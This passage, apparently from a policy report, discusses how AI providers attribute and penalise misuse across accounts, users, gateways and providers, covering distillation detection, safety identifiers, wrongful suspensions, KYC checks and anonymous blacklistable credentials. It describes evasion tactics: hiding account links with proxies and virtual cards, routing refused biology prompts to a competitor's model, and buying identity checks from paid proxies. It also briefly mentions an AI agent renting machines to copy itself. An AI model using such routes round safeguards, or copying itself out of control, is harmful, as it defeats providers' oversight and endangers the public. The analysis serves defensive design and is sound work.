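Suppose the software company in the running example is choosing a new model. It has ten accounts for ten teams, and a script splits one maths test across them to finish sooner. The accounts share a payment card and send similar questions in turn. The provider could correctly infer from this that the accounts belong to one actor, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the actor is distilling.

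Khilar tested a similar case in which ten innocent accounts worked through a standard set of school maths problems. The three versions of the content monitor raised an alarm in 87 to 100% of the 17 later weeks, about as often as they did for the campaigns. Khilar's timing tests also included a simulated company that spread one queue of work over ten keys. The classifier gave it the same label as a campaign that shuffled its keys, and the ranking from a seed picked out its keys without error.

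Each of these signs is strong evidence that the accounts belong together (a high likelihood ratio), but almost no evidence of whether their owner is distilling or benchmarking (a ratio close to 1). Collecting more such signs makes the provider surer of the link but barely helps it judge the purpose. If ten honest companies split work this way for every campaign that does, about ten of every eleven groups that a timing search finds will be honest.

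The provider therefore needs evidence that an honest company would be unlikely to produce, such as signs that someone has hidden the connection between accounts. A company that registers ten accounts in its own name and pays for them with its own card has not hidden the connection, but a relay may use a different invented name, virtual card and residential proxy for each account. A single virtual card is weak evidence, since some customers use one for privacy, but ten accounts that hide their connection while drawing on one queue of work are harder to explain.

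The purpose of the requests may also become clearer over time. A benchmark normally stops when it runs out of questions, and the company running it may repeat the same questions on the next model. A distiller wants a steady supply of new answers and may keep trying to extract reasoning that the provider withholds. Outside evidence can also help, as when Anthropic compared the timing of MiniMax's campaign with MiniMax's public product plans.

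### How much suspicion a member should carry

A provider can be wrong about whether a group of accounts is a campaign, and about whether an account belongs to the group. Suppose one week in 20 contains a campaign, and a monitor catches 90% of campaigns and raises a false alarm in 2% of the other weeks. In 1,000 weeks it will raise 45 true alarms and 19 false ones, so about 70% of its alarms are true. If 97% of the accounts it names in a true alarm are colluders, an account named in any alarm has a 68% chance of being a colluder.

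If the provider then uses timing to add more accounts, and 72% of the additions are correct when the alarm is true, an added account has about a 50% chance of being a colluder. These figures are only illustrative because they combine results from different experiments with an assumed rate of campaigns. They show how a provider with fairly good detectors could punish many innocent customers if it banned every account it linked.

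Further evidence against the group does not show which accounts belong to it. If a provider is 72% sure that an account is a member, and has no other evidence against that account, it should be no more than 72% sure that the account took part, even if the group's tally reaches 1,000. A system that copies the group's tally to every member fails to apply this limit. The provider can avoid this error by keeping the group's tally separate and recording each account's links to the group and their strength. If a link later proves false, the provider can remove the account from the group without working out which of its flags came from unrelated accounts.

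The provider also should not count the same evidence twice. If it added an account to a group because the account shared a proxy with banned accounts, it cannot treat that proxy as independent evidence for a ban.

Even when a provider correctly links an account to a reseller, the account's owner may be a victim, since a reseller's pool may include API keys stolen from honest companies. The provider should therefore check for signs of theft before it acts against the owner.

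Because the evidence linking accounts is uncertain, a provider's response should depend on how much it would hurt an innocent customer. Closer monitoring does relatively little harm, so a moderately strong link may justify it. A temporary limit or an identity check needs stronger evidence. When Anthropic suspects resale, it requires an identity check and bans accounts that fail it.

A provider should ban an account for its association with a group only if the provider has established the group's misuse and has at least two independent kinds of evidence that the account belongs to the group. Otherwise, the provider should wait for evidence of what the account itself has done. In both papers, Khilar wants people to review an alarm before the provider acts on it, and in the timing paper Khilar specifically advises against automatic enforcement.

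A campaign can use the time a review takes to collect more answers or move to new accounts, so the provider can limit the suspected accounts during the review. In the benchmarking case, the reviewer can also ask the company what it was doing. An honest company should be able to name the test and the employee who ran it. The question would alert a real campaign, so the provider should set the limits before asking.

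## Who should be penalised when one account serves many people, or one actor uses many companies?

When a subagent working for one of the software company's 200 users scans a stranger's server, the model provider knows which account sent the requests but not which user started the agent. The company can find out, because its users log in to its product. It may also know that the user is a security tester who had a client's permission. The provider can ask the company to label each user's requests, or it can penalise the whole company and leave it to find the user responsible.

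### How OpenAI's safety identifier works

OpenAI does both. A company using its models can attach a safety identifier, the scrambled username or email address described earlier, to each request. A user's identifier has to stay the same across requests, or OpenAI can't keep a tally for that user. According to OpenAI, identifiers do not carry over between its interfaces, so a company that adds live voice conversations has to send identifiers there separately.

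When a user may be breaking the rules, OpenAI can delay the answer while it runs more checks. An innocent user waits a little longer, and a request that fails the checks gets no answer. If OpenAI is highly confident of a violation, it blocks the user's identifier. Every later GPT-5 request with that identifier returns an error, but the other 199 users can keep working.

OpenAI also tracks high-risk requests by organisation. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the high-risk requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the whole organisation loses access to GPT-5. The deadline gives the organisation time to search its own logs for the user responsible.

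Different rules apply to the models OpenAI considers most capable of hacking. Under its *Cybersecurity checks*, a suspension lasts seven days unless support lifts it sooner. It may cover a single user if the company sends identifiers, and all 200 users if it doesn't.

OpenAI cannot currently undo its blocks for biological and chemical activity, so a company can restore service to a wrongly blocked user only by giving that user a new identifier. A dishonest company would do the same to help a guilty user escape a block.

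### What other providers do

Anthropic lets customers decide whether to send user IDs. Its *API Safeguards Tools* says that IDs help the company pinpoint violations, but doesn't promise that sending them will protect a customer's other users from penalties. It also suggests that customers warn, slow down or suspend users who repeatedly break the rules.

Google reviews suspicious activity by project, the unit to which a customer's API keys belong. The possible responses listed in Google's *Abuse monitoring* are an email to the customer, temporary limits, temporary suspension and, as a last resort, permanent closure. In a feature request on Google's AI developer forum, a developer whose customers talk to Gemini from their phones complained that one abusive user puts the whole API key at risk. The developer asked Google to accept a user ID and build it into the temporary token that each phone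 receives, so that the user could not alter the ID.

The large cloud platforms tend to question customers before suspending them. Microsoft typically lets a customer explain or fix the problem first, unless the abuse is severe or recurring. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has a similar process for one of its hosting services, described in *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection*. AWS may ask for information about the customer's use, and may suspend a customer that doesn't answer or won't comply.

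### Policing by the customer

Penalising the whole organisation gives the software company a strong reason to police its users, and it can do so in ways the model provider can't, such as telephoning the user who started the agent or requiring a deposit from new users. But if one person's flags can shut down the product, the company's safest course is to drop anyone who is flagged, including security testers who did nothing wrong. Those users can hardly appeal to the model provider, since they have no account with it.

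User identifiers reduce that pressure by confining the penalty to a single user, but they work only if the customer is honest and careful. A dishonest customer can invent a new identifier for every request. An honest customer that accepts any email address at registration can accidentally let a blocked user back in, because a new address gives the user a new identifier.

A provider can check for some cases where one user appears under several identifiers. A company with 200 users should not be sending 5,000 identifiers a month. If an identifier first appears minutes after a block and continues the blocked user's work, it probably belongs to the same person. The provider can also restrict new identifiers until they have some history, though this restricts honest new users too.

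### Gateways and prompts that nobody keeps

Many companies reach models through a gateway, a service that offers several providers' models over one connection. The provider then sees the gateway's account, which many companies share, each with its own users. OpenRouter, one such gateway, asks customers in its *User Tracking* documentation to send an identifier for each user. It combines that identifier with other details into a scrambled identity for providers that require one. Requests without a user identifier share one identity for the customer's whole account, so a block that one person triggers can affect everyone at that company.

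OpenRouter also lets a customer register its users and later deactivate them, but deactivation does not block their requests. A company that deactivates the user behind the scan still has to stop that user's agents itself.

Another gateway, Vercel's, passes on the customer's identifier unchanged. According to Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, the gateway sends the same value to OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, depending on whose model answers, even if it switches providers or a cloud platform runs the model. In principle, two providers could use the identifier to discover that they had suspected the same person.

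Some customers have arranged for the provider not to keep their prompts and answers, usually because they handle confidential material. The provider can still check each request as it arrives. OpenAI does this, sometimes cutting off an answer partway through, and it still limits a user or organisation that crosses a threshold. A provider can therefore keep a count of flags without keeping the text that produced them, but nobody can reread that text later. This is a loss because monitors in the experiments described earlier did better when they could read a user's suspicious prompts together. Microsoft warns that its detection may be less accurate when a customer has opted out of human review.

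The covert platform for life scientists that Anthropic banned in May 2026 exploited this gap. It sent its users' requests through a service that kept no data, and after the ban those users kept reaching Claude through partners with similar arrangements. Anthropic concluded that safe access to advanced biological capabilities requires some data retention, as well as evidence about the user's account and institution.

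Cloud platforms are becoming less willing to serve customers without storing their traffic. Microsoft lets only certain customers apply for modified monitoring. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, some customers are exempt from storage until 31 December 2026, after which Amazon will keep their traffic for up to 30 days. Amazon does not share the stored text with the companies that made the models. Someone who uses the same model both through Amazon and directly from its maker may therefore have a separate tally at each company, with neither company able to read the other's records.

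### Keeping several tallies at once

A provider can record each flag against the session, the end user, the account and the organisation at once, and set a different threshold and response for each.

Suppose, as before, that each of the 200 users sets off one false alarm every 20 months, so the company gets about ten a month. The provider acts against a user who gets three flags in a month, and against the company if it gets 20. If the false alarms are independent, the provider will wrongly act against one of the 200 users about once every 21 years, and against the company about once every 24 years.

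The company's tally can reveal misuse that the users' tallies miss. If someone spreads 20 flagged acts evenly over ten identifiers, each identifier gets only two flags, but the company's tally is certain to reach 20. If the same person uses one identifier, the provider blocks it at the third flag, and the company's tally will probably stay well below its threshold. A patient wrongdoer can still hide among the false alarms, because five extra flags a month, spread over several identifiers, would push the company to its threshold in only about one month in twelve.

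| Tally held against | Example of a trigger | Response | Who suffers if it is a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session | One apparent scan | Delay answers or pause the agent | One user, for minutes or hours |
| End user | Three flags in a month | Block the identifier for a week | One user, for a week |
| Account | New identifiers that continue a blocked user's work | Verify who runs the account and ask for an explanation | The company's administrators |
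| Organisation | 20 flags in a month and no adequate explanation | Suspend access after notice | All 200 users |

In the running example, the scan would pause the session, stopping the agent and its eight subagents until somebody looked at what they were doing. The provider would not need to know which subagent ran the scan or who its user was.

False alarms are rarely fully independent. If the company releases a feature that makes every user's agent test network connections, the company could collect 50 flags in a day without any wrongdoing. The provider should therefore ask the company for an explanation before suspending everyone. It should also remove a user's flags from the company's tally once the company has dealt with that user. Otherwise, a company gains nothing by finding and reporting its own wrongdoers.

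Some acts are too dangerous for this sequence. If an agent is in the middle of a break-in, the provider should cut off access at whatever level is needed to stop it, then restore access to the users who had no part in it.

### Wrongful suspensions in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts at Belo, an Argentine financial technology company. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026), the notice did not specify which rule anyone had broken, and Belo could appeal only through a Google Form. Belo's chief executive complained publicly, and Anthropic restored access after 15 hours. The only apparent explanation was a false positive. The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026), an entry in its database of AI incidents, attributes the mistake to automated safeguards.

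Belo's employees had separate accounts, so if one person's activity had caused the alarm, Anthropic could have suspended only that person. Separate identifiers allow a provider to limit a penalty to one person, but don't guarantee that it will.

In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, an employee of an agricultural technology company, writing as alpinisme, described a similar suspension of about 70 users. The employee recalled getting a personal email with a link for an individual appeal, and searching through recent activity for the cause. Colleagues realised that the whole organisation had lost access only when they compared messages. Nobody had warned the company's administrators, who were best placed to investigate.

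Suspending a customer who runs a product can affect many more people. In *Production Outage (5,000+ Users Impacted)*, sanjay_kinta (2026) reported that an automated system at Google had suspended a financial app's project over a Gemini API key without usage restrictions. The developer called the flag a false positive and said the outage affected more than 5,000 users. Even if the key was a real risk, Google could have disabled it and left the rest of the project running.

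A provider that sells many services can also make a penalty too broad by extending it to services unrelated to the violation. In November, a developer lost an entire Google account while trying to use Antigravity, Google's programming tool. Sharma (2026), in *A Google account ban just went viral*, reports that Google said its system for detecting hijacked accounts had suspended the account by mistake, and that the suspension was unrelated to AI use. Google added that misuse of Gemini or Antigravity disables only the misused service, after a warning. However, its written policies allow broader penalties. Under Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, repeated violations may lead to restrictions on the person's Google account, and Google reserves the right to respond to serious violations by Gemini API customers by closing access to "other Google services", which for many people would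 include email.

On 5 June 2026 OpenAI restored a batch of accounts it said it had "incorrectly suspended". The incident lasted 2 hours and 42 minutes, according to Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026). Madbaron (2026), a customer who had appealed immediately, did not get their account back. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, they wrote that OpenAI restored the accounts of people who had not appealed, but that support could not reopen the cases of people whose appeals had been rejected, because those decisions were final. An OpenAI employee replied that Madbaron's ban came a day before the mass error and that specialists had reviewed it by hand.

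The exchange does not show whether the ban was justified. OpenAI confirmed that support cannot reverse a final decision or start a second review. That rule is hard to defend, because the first people to appeal after a faulty update have their appeals reviewed before anyone knows the update was faulty. A provider should reopen rejected appeals whenever it discovers an error that could have affected them.

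The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026) that, according to Anthropic's published figures, the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and upheld 42,000 of them. 新智元 takes the 10.5% success rate as a sign that Anthropic would rather ban 10,000 innocent users than miss one guilty one.

The figures don't support that, because an operator with thousands of fake accounts can appeal too, and a provider should reject those appeals. The figures suggest that Anthropic reversed about 230 bans a day, but they don't show that 99.6% of the bans were correct, because many innocent people may have given up without appealing. To estimate its error rate, a provider could have people review a random sample of bans, including those that nobody appealed.

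Appeals also depend on evidence that may not last. Google keeps Gemini API prompts for 55 days to detect violations, so it may have nothing left to review if someone appeals after three months, unless it keeps flagged prompts longer. A provider that bans people permanently should keep the evidence for as long as they can appeal, or lift the ban when it deletes the evidence.

Providers sometimes keep notices vague to avoid teaching attackers how detection works. This gives only limited protection, because the simulated attackers described earlier learned to evade a monitor just by observing which requests it blocked. A provider can usually tell a company's administrator the rule involved, the time of the activity and the user identifier without revealing the detection threshold. The software company would need at least these details to find the user who started the agent.

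### One operator, several providers

A wrongdoer can also divide work among providers. The Chinese studio behind the fake dating apps described earlier gave each company's models a separate job. Claude ran the conversations, using more than 4,700 invented personas. A small model from another provider suggested replies for the real people the studio hired to make video calls and reassure suspicious users. It also scored the attractiveness of faces and screened photos and voice recordings. A third model produced the profile pictures.

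Each job resembled ordinary business. Editing portraits is normal for a photo app, as is suggesting replies for a messaging assistant. The instructions to Claude also resembled those for a legitimate companion app, and Anthropic found that no single exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money. If the image provider had kept a tally of suspicion against the studio, it might never have risen, however long the studio stayed.

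The studio presumably chose some of these models because they suited the work, but the platform for life scientists divided its requests to avoid safeguards. Its developer built a fallback that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse, and later wrote a test that failed if certain biology prompts reached Claude. Anthropic therefore had fewer suspicious requests to count, while the users still got their answers. A provider that improves its safeguards may count fewer suspicious requests because the worst ones have gone to other providers.

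### What the companies share

In the dating-app case, Anthropic gave the relevant findings to the other AI labs whose models the studio had used. It told Apple and Google how the apps had evaded app-store review, and published the studio's web domains, app names and a proxy address for anyone to check. It also told affected labs about the life-science platform, and alerted other companies when people developing weapons with Claude had also used their services.

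This sort of sharing mostly happens after one company has completed an investigation. The White House wants more of it for distillation. The memo from the president's science adviser, known as NSTM-4, is addressed to the heads of federal agencies, and Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* dates it to 23 April 2026. According to Defense One (2026), the government will give companies more information about large distillation attempts, partly so that they can "better coordinate against such attacks", and will work with them on best practices.

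Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Newsday that separating distillation from legitimate requests would be like looking for needles in a haystack, but that labs could help each other by sharing information and the government could facilitate this. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) notes that OpenAI has also called for intelligence sharing, but argues that such measures are only defensive and that distillers will continue until they face sanctions.

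Antitrust law complicates coordination between providers. In the United States, an agreement among competitors to refuse a customer can count as an illegal boycott, and a White House memo cannot exempt companies from the law. Providers take little legal risk when they warn each other that a proxy address belongs to a fraud operation, as long as each decides for itself what to do. They take much more risk if they agree that all of them will ban anyone one of them bans, particularly when the banned company is a rival. Moonshot and Alibaba compete with the American developers that accuse them, so a court might have to decide whether a joint ban was protecting the developers' models or their market share.

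### When a ban follows someone everywhere

The more serious objection to a shared blacklist is that it could shut an innocent person out of every service without a hearing. Suppose an innocent person uses five providers, each of which wrongly bans one in 1,000 innocent customers a year. If the providers share nothing and their errors are independent, the chance of being banned by all five in a year is one in a thousand trillion. If a ban by one leads to bans by all, the chance is about one in 200. In practice the errors would overlap, because unusual but innocent work may look suspicious to every provider. Even so, the blacklist would make total exclusion far more likely.

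After Belo's suspension, its chief executive advised against relying on a single provider. Several readers agreed and recommended keeping a second AI service running. A second service protects a company from one provider's mistake only if the second provider decides independently whether to suspend the company.

A person on a shared list could also find no company willing to hear an appeal. The second provider has no evidence of its own to reconsider, and the first may regard the case as closed. Even if the first provider reverses its ban, as Anthropic did within a day for Belo, the others may not hear about it. One mistake can also look like two independent findings if provider B bans someone because provider A did, and A then treats B's ban as confirmation.

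User identifiers could make such lists easier to build. If two companies scramble the same email address by the same method, they get the same result. A provider could then recognise one person across unrelated products, and two providers could compare their lists. A software company can prevent this by giving each user a random identifier that it uses nowhere else. The provider can still keep a running tally for each user, but a block applies only within that company's product.

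Providers can get much of the benefit of sharing without a common blacklist by exchanging evidence instead of verdicts. A report should include what the first provider observed, when, and how sure it is, and should expire unless the provider renews it. The proxy address in the dating-app case dates from April, and by the time Anthropic published it in September it might have belonged to someone else. The recipient can treat the report as a reason to look more closely, but should ban the customer only if it finds misuse on its own service or can examine the original evidence. If it bans the customer, it should say which company supplied the report, so that the customer can challenge it there. The first provider should send any correction to everyone who received the report.

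## Would verifying customers' identities solve the problem?

A banned customer can return with a new email address, phone number or payment card, but it is much harder to return as a new person. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks verify a customer's legal identity before or during service, so a provider could keep a tally against that person or company and find it again when they returned. These checks make new identities far more expensive but still obtainable, because some people sell the use of their own documents. Checking a company's identity also doesn't reveal which of its 200 users started an agent.

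### How banks add up cash

US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in one day. A customer could try to avoid a report by depositing $6,000 in the morning and $6,000 in the afternoon, but a bank must add up transactions that it knows are by or for the same person, so it would report $12,000. It would do the same if two employees of a shop each deposited $6,000 of the shop's takings, because both deposits are for the same owner.

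Each bank adds up only its own transactions, so the customer could still take half the cash to a second bank. Congress therefore outlawed structuring, which means splitting transactions to avoid a report. It is an offence even if the money was honestly earned. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) attributes the offence to the PATRIOT Act of 2001, but it dates from the Money Laundering Control Act of 1986.

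Egan and Heim recount that regulators did not enforce the reporting requirement from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp increase in reports and more evasion by customers. In fiscal year 2023, the Treasury's financial crimes unit received about 20.8 million cash reports and 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity.

The reports give investigators a trail, but it is hard to show how much crime they prevent. Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?*, estimated that the controls affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances. That figure depends on rough guesses about how much criminals earn, and it can't include crimes the controls deterred. The costs are large on any estimate. Egan and Heim cite figures from LexisNexis, which sells compliance tools, of $40.7 billion for American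 financial institutions in 2022 and $274.1 billion worldwide.

The structuring offence has also hurt innocent people. Some small businesses deposit less than $10,000 at a time for ordinary reasons, such as an insurance limit on the cash they keep, and their deposits look like structuring. In 2017 the inspector general for the US tax agency reported that the agency's investigators had enforced the structuring laws mainly against people whose money came from legal sources. The company that splits a benchmark over ten accounts is in a similar position, because it produces a suspicious pattern for an innocent reason.

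A model provider that verified its customers could copy the first of these rules and count all of one person's accounts towards one tally. AI has no equivalent of the second rule, the law against structuring, although dividing requests among providers to stay below their thresholds may break their terms.

### Checks on buyers of computing power

Most government proposals to bring KYC to AI concern the companies that rent out computing power. Egan and Heim proposed that the US require these companies to check any customer whose project approaches a set amount of computation. They suggested starting at roughly the amount used to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million, so the rule would have covered only a handful of models in 2023. The companies bill by the chip-hour, so they can work out a project's total computation without looking at the customer's data.

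Above the threshold, the provider would verify the company, its directors and its beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it). It would keep records, watch for use that didn't fit the stated project, and report customers that matched a government profile of high risk. Egan and Heim also wanted to ensure that anyone renting compute is a legitimate legal entity, so that an AI agent trying to copy itself could not rent machines on its own.

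Some customers would probably respond by structuring, which means dividing a large training run into projects that each fall below the threshold. One provider might recognise a single customer behind several accounts, but to spot a customer who used several providers, the providers would have to share information, which antitrust law may restrict. Providers would also struggle to verify what a customer was doing, because some cloud services are built so that the provider cannot see what runs on them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a stricter version in which providers log all use against unique user identities and refuse large amounts of compute to anyone unverified.

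The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, proposed a rule in January 2024 in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*. The rule would make American cloud companies and their resellers verify the identity of foreign customers, however little compute they use. According to Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, the checks would extend to anyone who owns at least 25% of a customer or exercises substantial control over it. Cloud companies would probably have to ask American customers for some evidence too, since they can't otherwise tell who is foreign.

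i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, argued that the proposal's definition of a cloud service had no coherent scope, gave too little guidance on what an adequate check would be, and ignored which companies actually have access to customers' details. The last point matters wherever there are resellers, because a cloud company may know only the reseller. The technology think tank ITIF, in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), supported the aim of keeping foreign attackers off American servers but thought the measures would not achieve it.

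The proposal has not advanced since. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* records that the consultation closed on 29 April 2024, and in spring 2026 it still listed the department as processing the responses. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, also lists the proposal as not enacted. Part of its legal basis is gone. The identity checks rest on a January 2021 executive order, but a requirement to report the training of large AI models came from an October 2023 order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

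A different rule, also from BIS, took effect on 19 November 2026. Until then, a Chinese company that could not import an advanced chip could legally use one in another country over the internet. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's summary, traces this gap to a 2009 opinion in which BIS concluded that export controls did not cover providing computing power through the cloud. BIS (2026) says the new rule brings remote access into line with the controls on shipping the chips.

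Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone supplying advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence.

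The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of a measure called total processing performance, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Like the banks, the data centres have to add up totals, and sites networked to work as one share a single threshold. Unconnected data centres appear to have separate thresholds, so a customer might still spread its work among them.

None of these rules would apply to the software company in the running example, because it buys a model's answers and doesn't rent chips for training. Egan and Heim leave the use of models out of their plan. Checking model users is also very different from checking compute buyers. Few companies buy enough compute to train a leading model, and those that do already spend millions and negotiate contracts, so proving their identity adds little burden. A model provider has millions of customers, many of whom pay $20 a month or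 nothing, and a passport check may put off an honest person who wants help with a letter.

### Checks on users of models

AI companies have introduced identity checks voluntarily. In April 2025 OpenAI began requiring organisations to verify themselves before using some of its newer models and features. Someone from the organisation must show a government-issued ID from a supported country, and each ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days. An attacker who wants 112 verified organisations at once therefore needs 112 people's IDs, though one who can wait needs fewer, because each ID can verify about four organisations a year.

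The limit makes organisations harder to replace, but it ties each one to a single person, who may have nothing to do with how the organisation uses the models. If an administrator at the software company showed a passport, OpenAI would learn nothing about the user whose agent ran the scan.

OpenAI also uses identity checks to decide who may do risky work. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it announced a programme that would give vetted life-science and biodefence organisations a less restricted version of the model. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which began in February 2026, lets people who verify their identity, and companies that apply on behalf of their staff, do defensive security work with fewer interruptions. A security tester with this status has a privilege to lose. The provider can also treat a scan by an approved tester as weaker evidence of wrongdoing, because innocent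 testers often scan servers. But an account with fewer restrictions is also more valuable to someone who steals it.

Anthropic checks the identity of some individual Claude users. PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks, Anthropic Says* (2026) reported the plans in June. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, users may be asked to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities, during routine platform integrity checks, or as part of other safety and compliance measures. Signs of resale can also trigger a request. The user photographs a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic doesn't accept photocopies, digital IDs or temporary papers.

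A contractor, Persona, collects and keeps the images. Anthropic can view them through Persona's system, for example to review an appeal, but does not store copies. Anthropic says it uses the data to confirm who the user is and to meet legal and safety obligations, and will not train its models on it.

In October 2026 some people complained that passing the check had got them banned. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) described a Russian citizen living in New Zealand on a four-year visa, who paid for Claude and used it at work. Anthropic charged the user for the subscription and blocked the account two days later, immediately after the user uploaded a Russian passport. Russians in Georgia and Armenia reported similar bans. One of them published a letter that attributed the ban to "a large number of signals" without specifying them.

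Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) explains that Anthropic's published rules exclude people who are physically in an unsupported country such as Russia or China, companies registered there and their employees anywhere in the world, and companies controlled by owners from those countries. The rules don't exclude anyone for their nationality, so a Russian in New Zealand may use Claude if employed by a local firm, but not if working remotely for a firm in Moscow. Checking that person's passport wouldn't show which firm employs them.

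Nobody outside Anthropic knows what caused the bans. Meduza found no comment from the company, and some people with Chinese passports had passed the check. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) noted that there was no independent evidence that nationality alone was responsible. Other things may have counted against the banned users, such as logging in through a VPN, which hides a user's location. Some of the people who complained online may also have been rightly banned.

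If Anthropic does treat a Russian passport as strong evidence that someone is in Russia, it will wrongly ban some emigrants. Suppose six in ten Russian passport holders who reach the check are in Russia. Banning all of them would be wrong in four cases out of ten. Anthropic could instead ask for evidence of where a person lives and works, which is what its rule is about, but it would have to collect even more personal data.

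### A market in verified people

In November 2026, reports appeared of middlemen who pay other people to take identity checks for customers. Antipov (2026), in *Российский IT спасают мигранты со строек. Без них Claude не открывается*, described middlemen in Russia who charged 4,000 to 5,000 roubles, very roughly $50, to get a customer's account verified. On building sites and at other workplaces, they recruited citizens of Tajikistan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, where Claude is available.

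A second report, *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес* (Antipov, 2026), concerns Chinese sellers. It retells a viral post whose writer claimed to have travelled from Bali to Sumatra by motorcycle, offering villagers cash to take the identity check in person. Nobody has independently confirmed that any such deal went through, but a Hong Kong news outlet found advertisements for accounts in Indonesians' names at 350 to 2,400 yuan (about $50 to $350), depending on the subscription. The sellers did not guarantee that the accounts would keep working.

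At roughly $50 each, the 112 identities in the earlier splitting example would cost about $5,600, compared with about $11 if the provider asked only for a British phone number. The 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's February report would cost $1.2 million, which a company training a leading model could afford. But if Anthropic banned every account within two hours, the 42,000 daily replacements calculated earlier for Alibaba would cost $2.1 million a day, and Alibaba would have to find that many new people every day. Verification therefore works best against large campaigns when the provider also bans accounts quickly, but it adds only $50 to the cost of a break-in that needs a single account.

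Better detection of forged documents won't end this market, because the documents are real. Antipov cites Persona's figures for the first half of 2026, when it rejected over 27 million selfies as fraudulent across all its clients. In 86.2% of those cases, someone had presented a fake image or another imitation to the camera. A villager holding her own identity card isn't using an imitation of any kind. The figures also cover only the attempts that Persona caught.

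The provider could repeat the check at random times, so that the seller would have to find the same villager again. It could also look more closely at accounts whose activity doesn't match the verified identity, such as one verified in rural Sumatra that always runs during Shanghai office hours. But the Russian complaints suggest that migrants and travellers produce such mismatches too.

Some services check only that a person is present. In October 2026, the social network X began asking accounts flagged for automated-looking activity to pass a "liveness check", according to MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness* (2026). This check stops a program that has no human helper. Unless the service also compares faces between accounts, one person could pass it for a hundred accounts, each with its own tally.

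### A tally for someone whose name stays hidden

To keep a tally of suspicion against a person, a provider needs to know that they are the same person as before, but it doesn't need their name. Cryptographers have designed several ways for people to prove they are the same person without revealing their name.

Suppose an issuer, such as a government office, checks that Maria is a real person who hasn't applied before and approves one secret number on her phone. In practice the phone can create this number without showing it to the issuer. Say Maria's number is 7. Each service has its own public number, such as 2 for one AI provider and 3 for another. When Maria registers with the first provider, her phone raises 2 to the power of 7, which gives 128, then divides by 23 and keeps the remainder, 13. For the second provider, it raises 3 to the power of 7, which gives 2,187, then divides by 23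 and keeps the remainder, 2.

Maria is now number 13 to the first provider and number 2 to the second. Her phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows the provider that the number came from an approved secret but reveals nothing else about the secret. If the first provider bans number 13 and Maria registers again with a new email address, her phone can only produce 13 again. With numbers this small, anyone could find the 7 by trial and error. Real systems use numbers so large that this is infeasible, so the two providers can't tell that their customers are the same person.

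In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) propose such a system so that people can prove online that they are human. An issuer must give each person at most one credential, and a person's activity with different services must stay unlinkable even if the services and the issuer pool their records. Adler and colleagues expect several issuers to exist, so a person could hold a few credentials. If a provider accepted five issuers, an attacker could have five tallies and collect nine flags on each, 45 in total, without reaching a threshold of ten. That is far fewer than someone with unlimited email addresses could collect.

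With the user identifiers described earlier, a dishonest company can let a blocked user back in by replacing that user's identifier. If each of the software company's 200 users had to present a number derived from a personal secret, the provider could block one of them without learning the person's name, and the company could not undo the block.

A fixed number still lets one service link everything Maria does there, which may be enough to identify her. *Blacklistable Anonymous Credentials* (Tsang, Au and colleagues, 2007) describes a system that removes that link. For every visit, the phone picks a new starting number and sends it with the result, as a pair called a ticket. Maria's first ticket might be 2 and 13, and her second 3 and 2. The service can't tell that they came from the same person.

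If the service later decides that the first visit was abusive, it blacklists that ticket. From then on, every visitor has to prove that their secret does not turn 2 into 13. A visitor whose secret is 5 can do so, since 2 to the power of 5 is 32, which leaves 9. Maria can't, so the service turns her away without learning who she is or which other visits were hers. Earlier systems relied on an official who could unmask wrongdoers, and users had to trust that official not to abuse the power.

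Each visitor has to prove something about every ticket on the blacklist, so the work grows with the list. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in half a year, and a list that long would make the original design too slow to use. Later systems reduced the work. A 2010 version by the same researchers in effect counts each person's bad tickets and turns the person away only after a chosen number.

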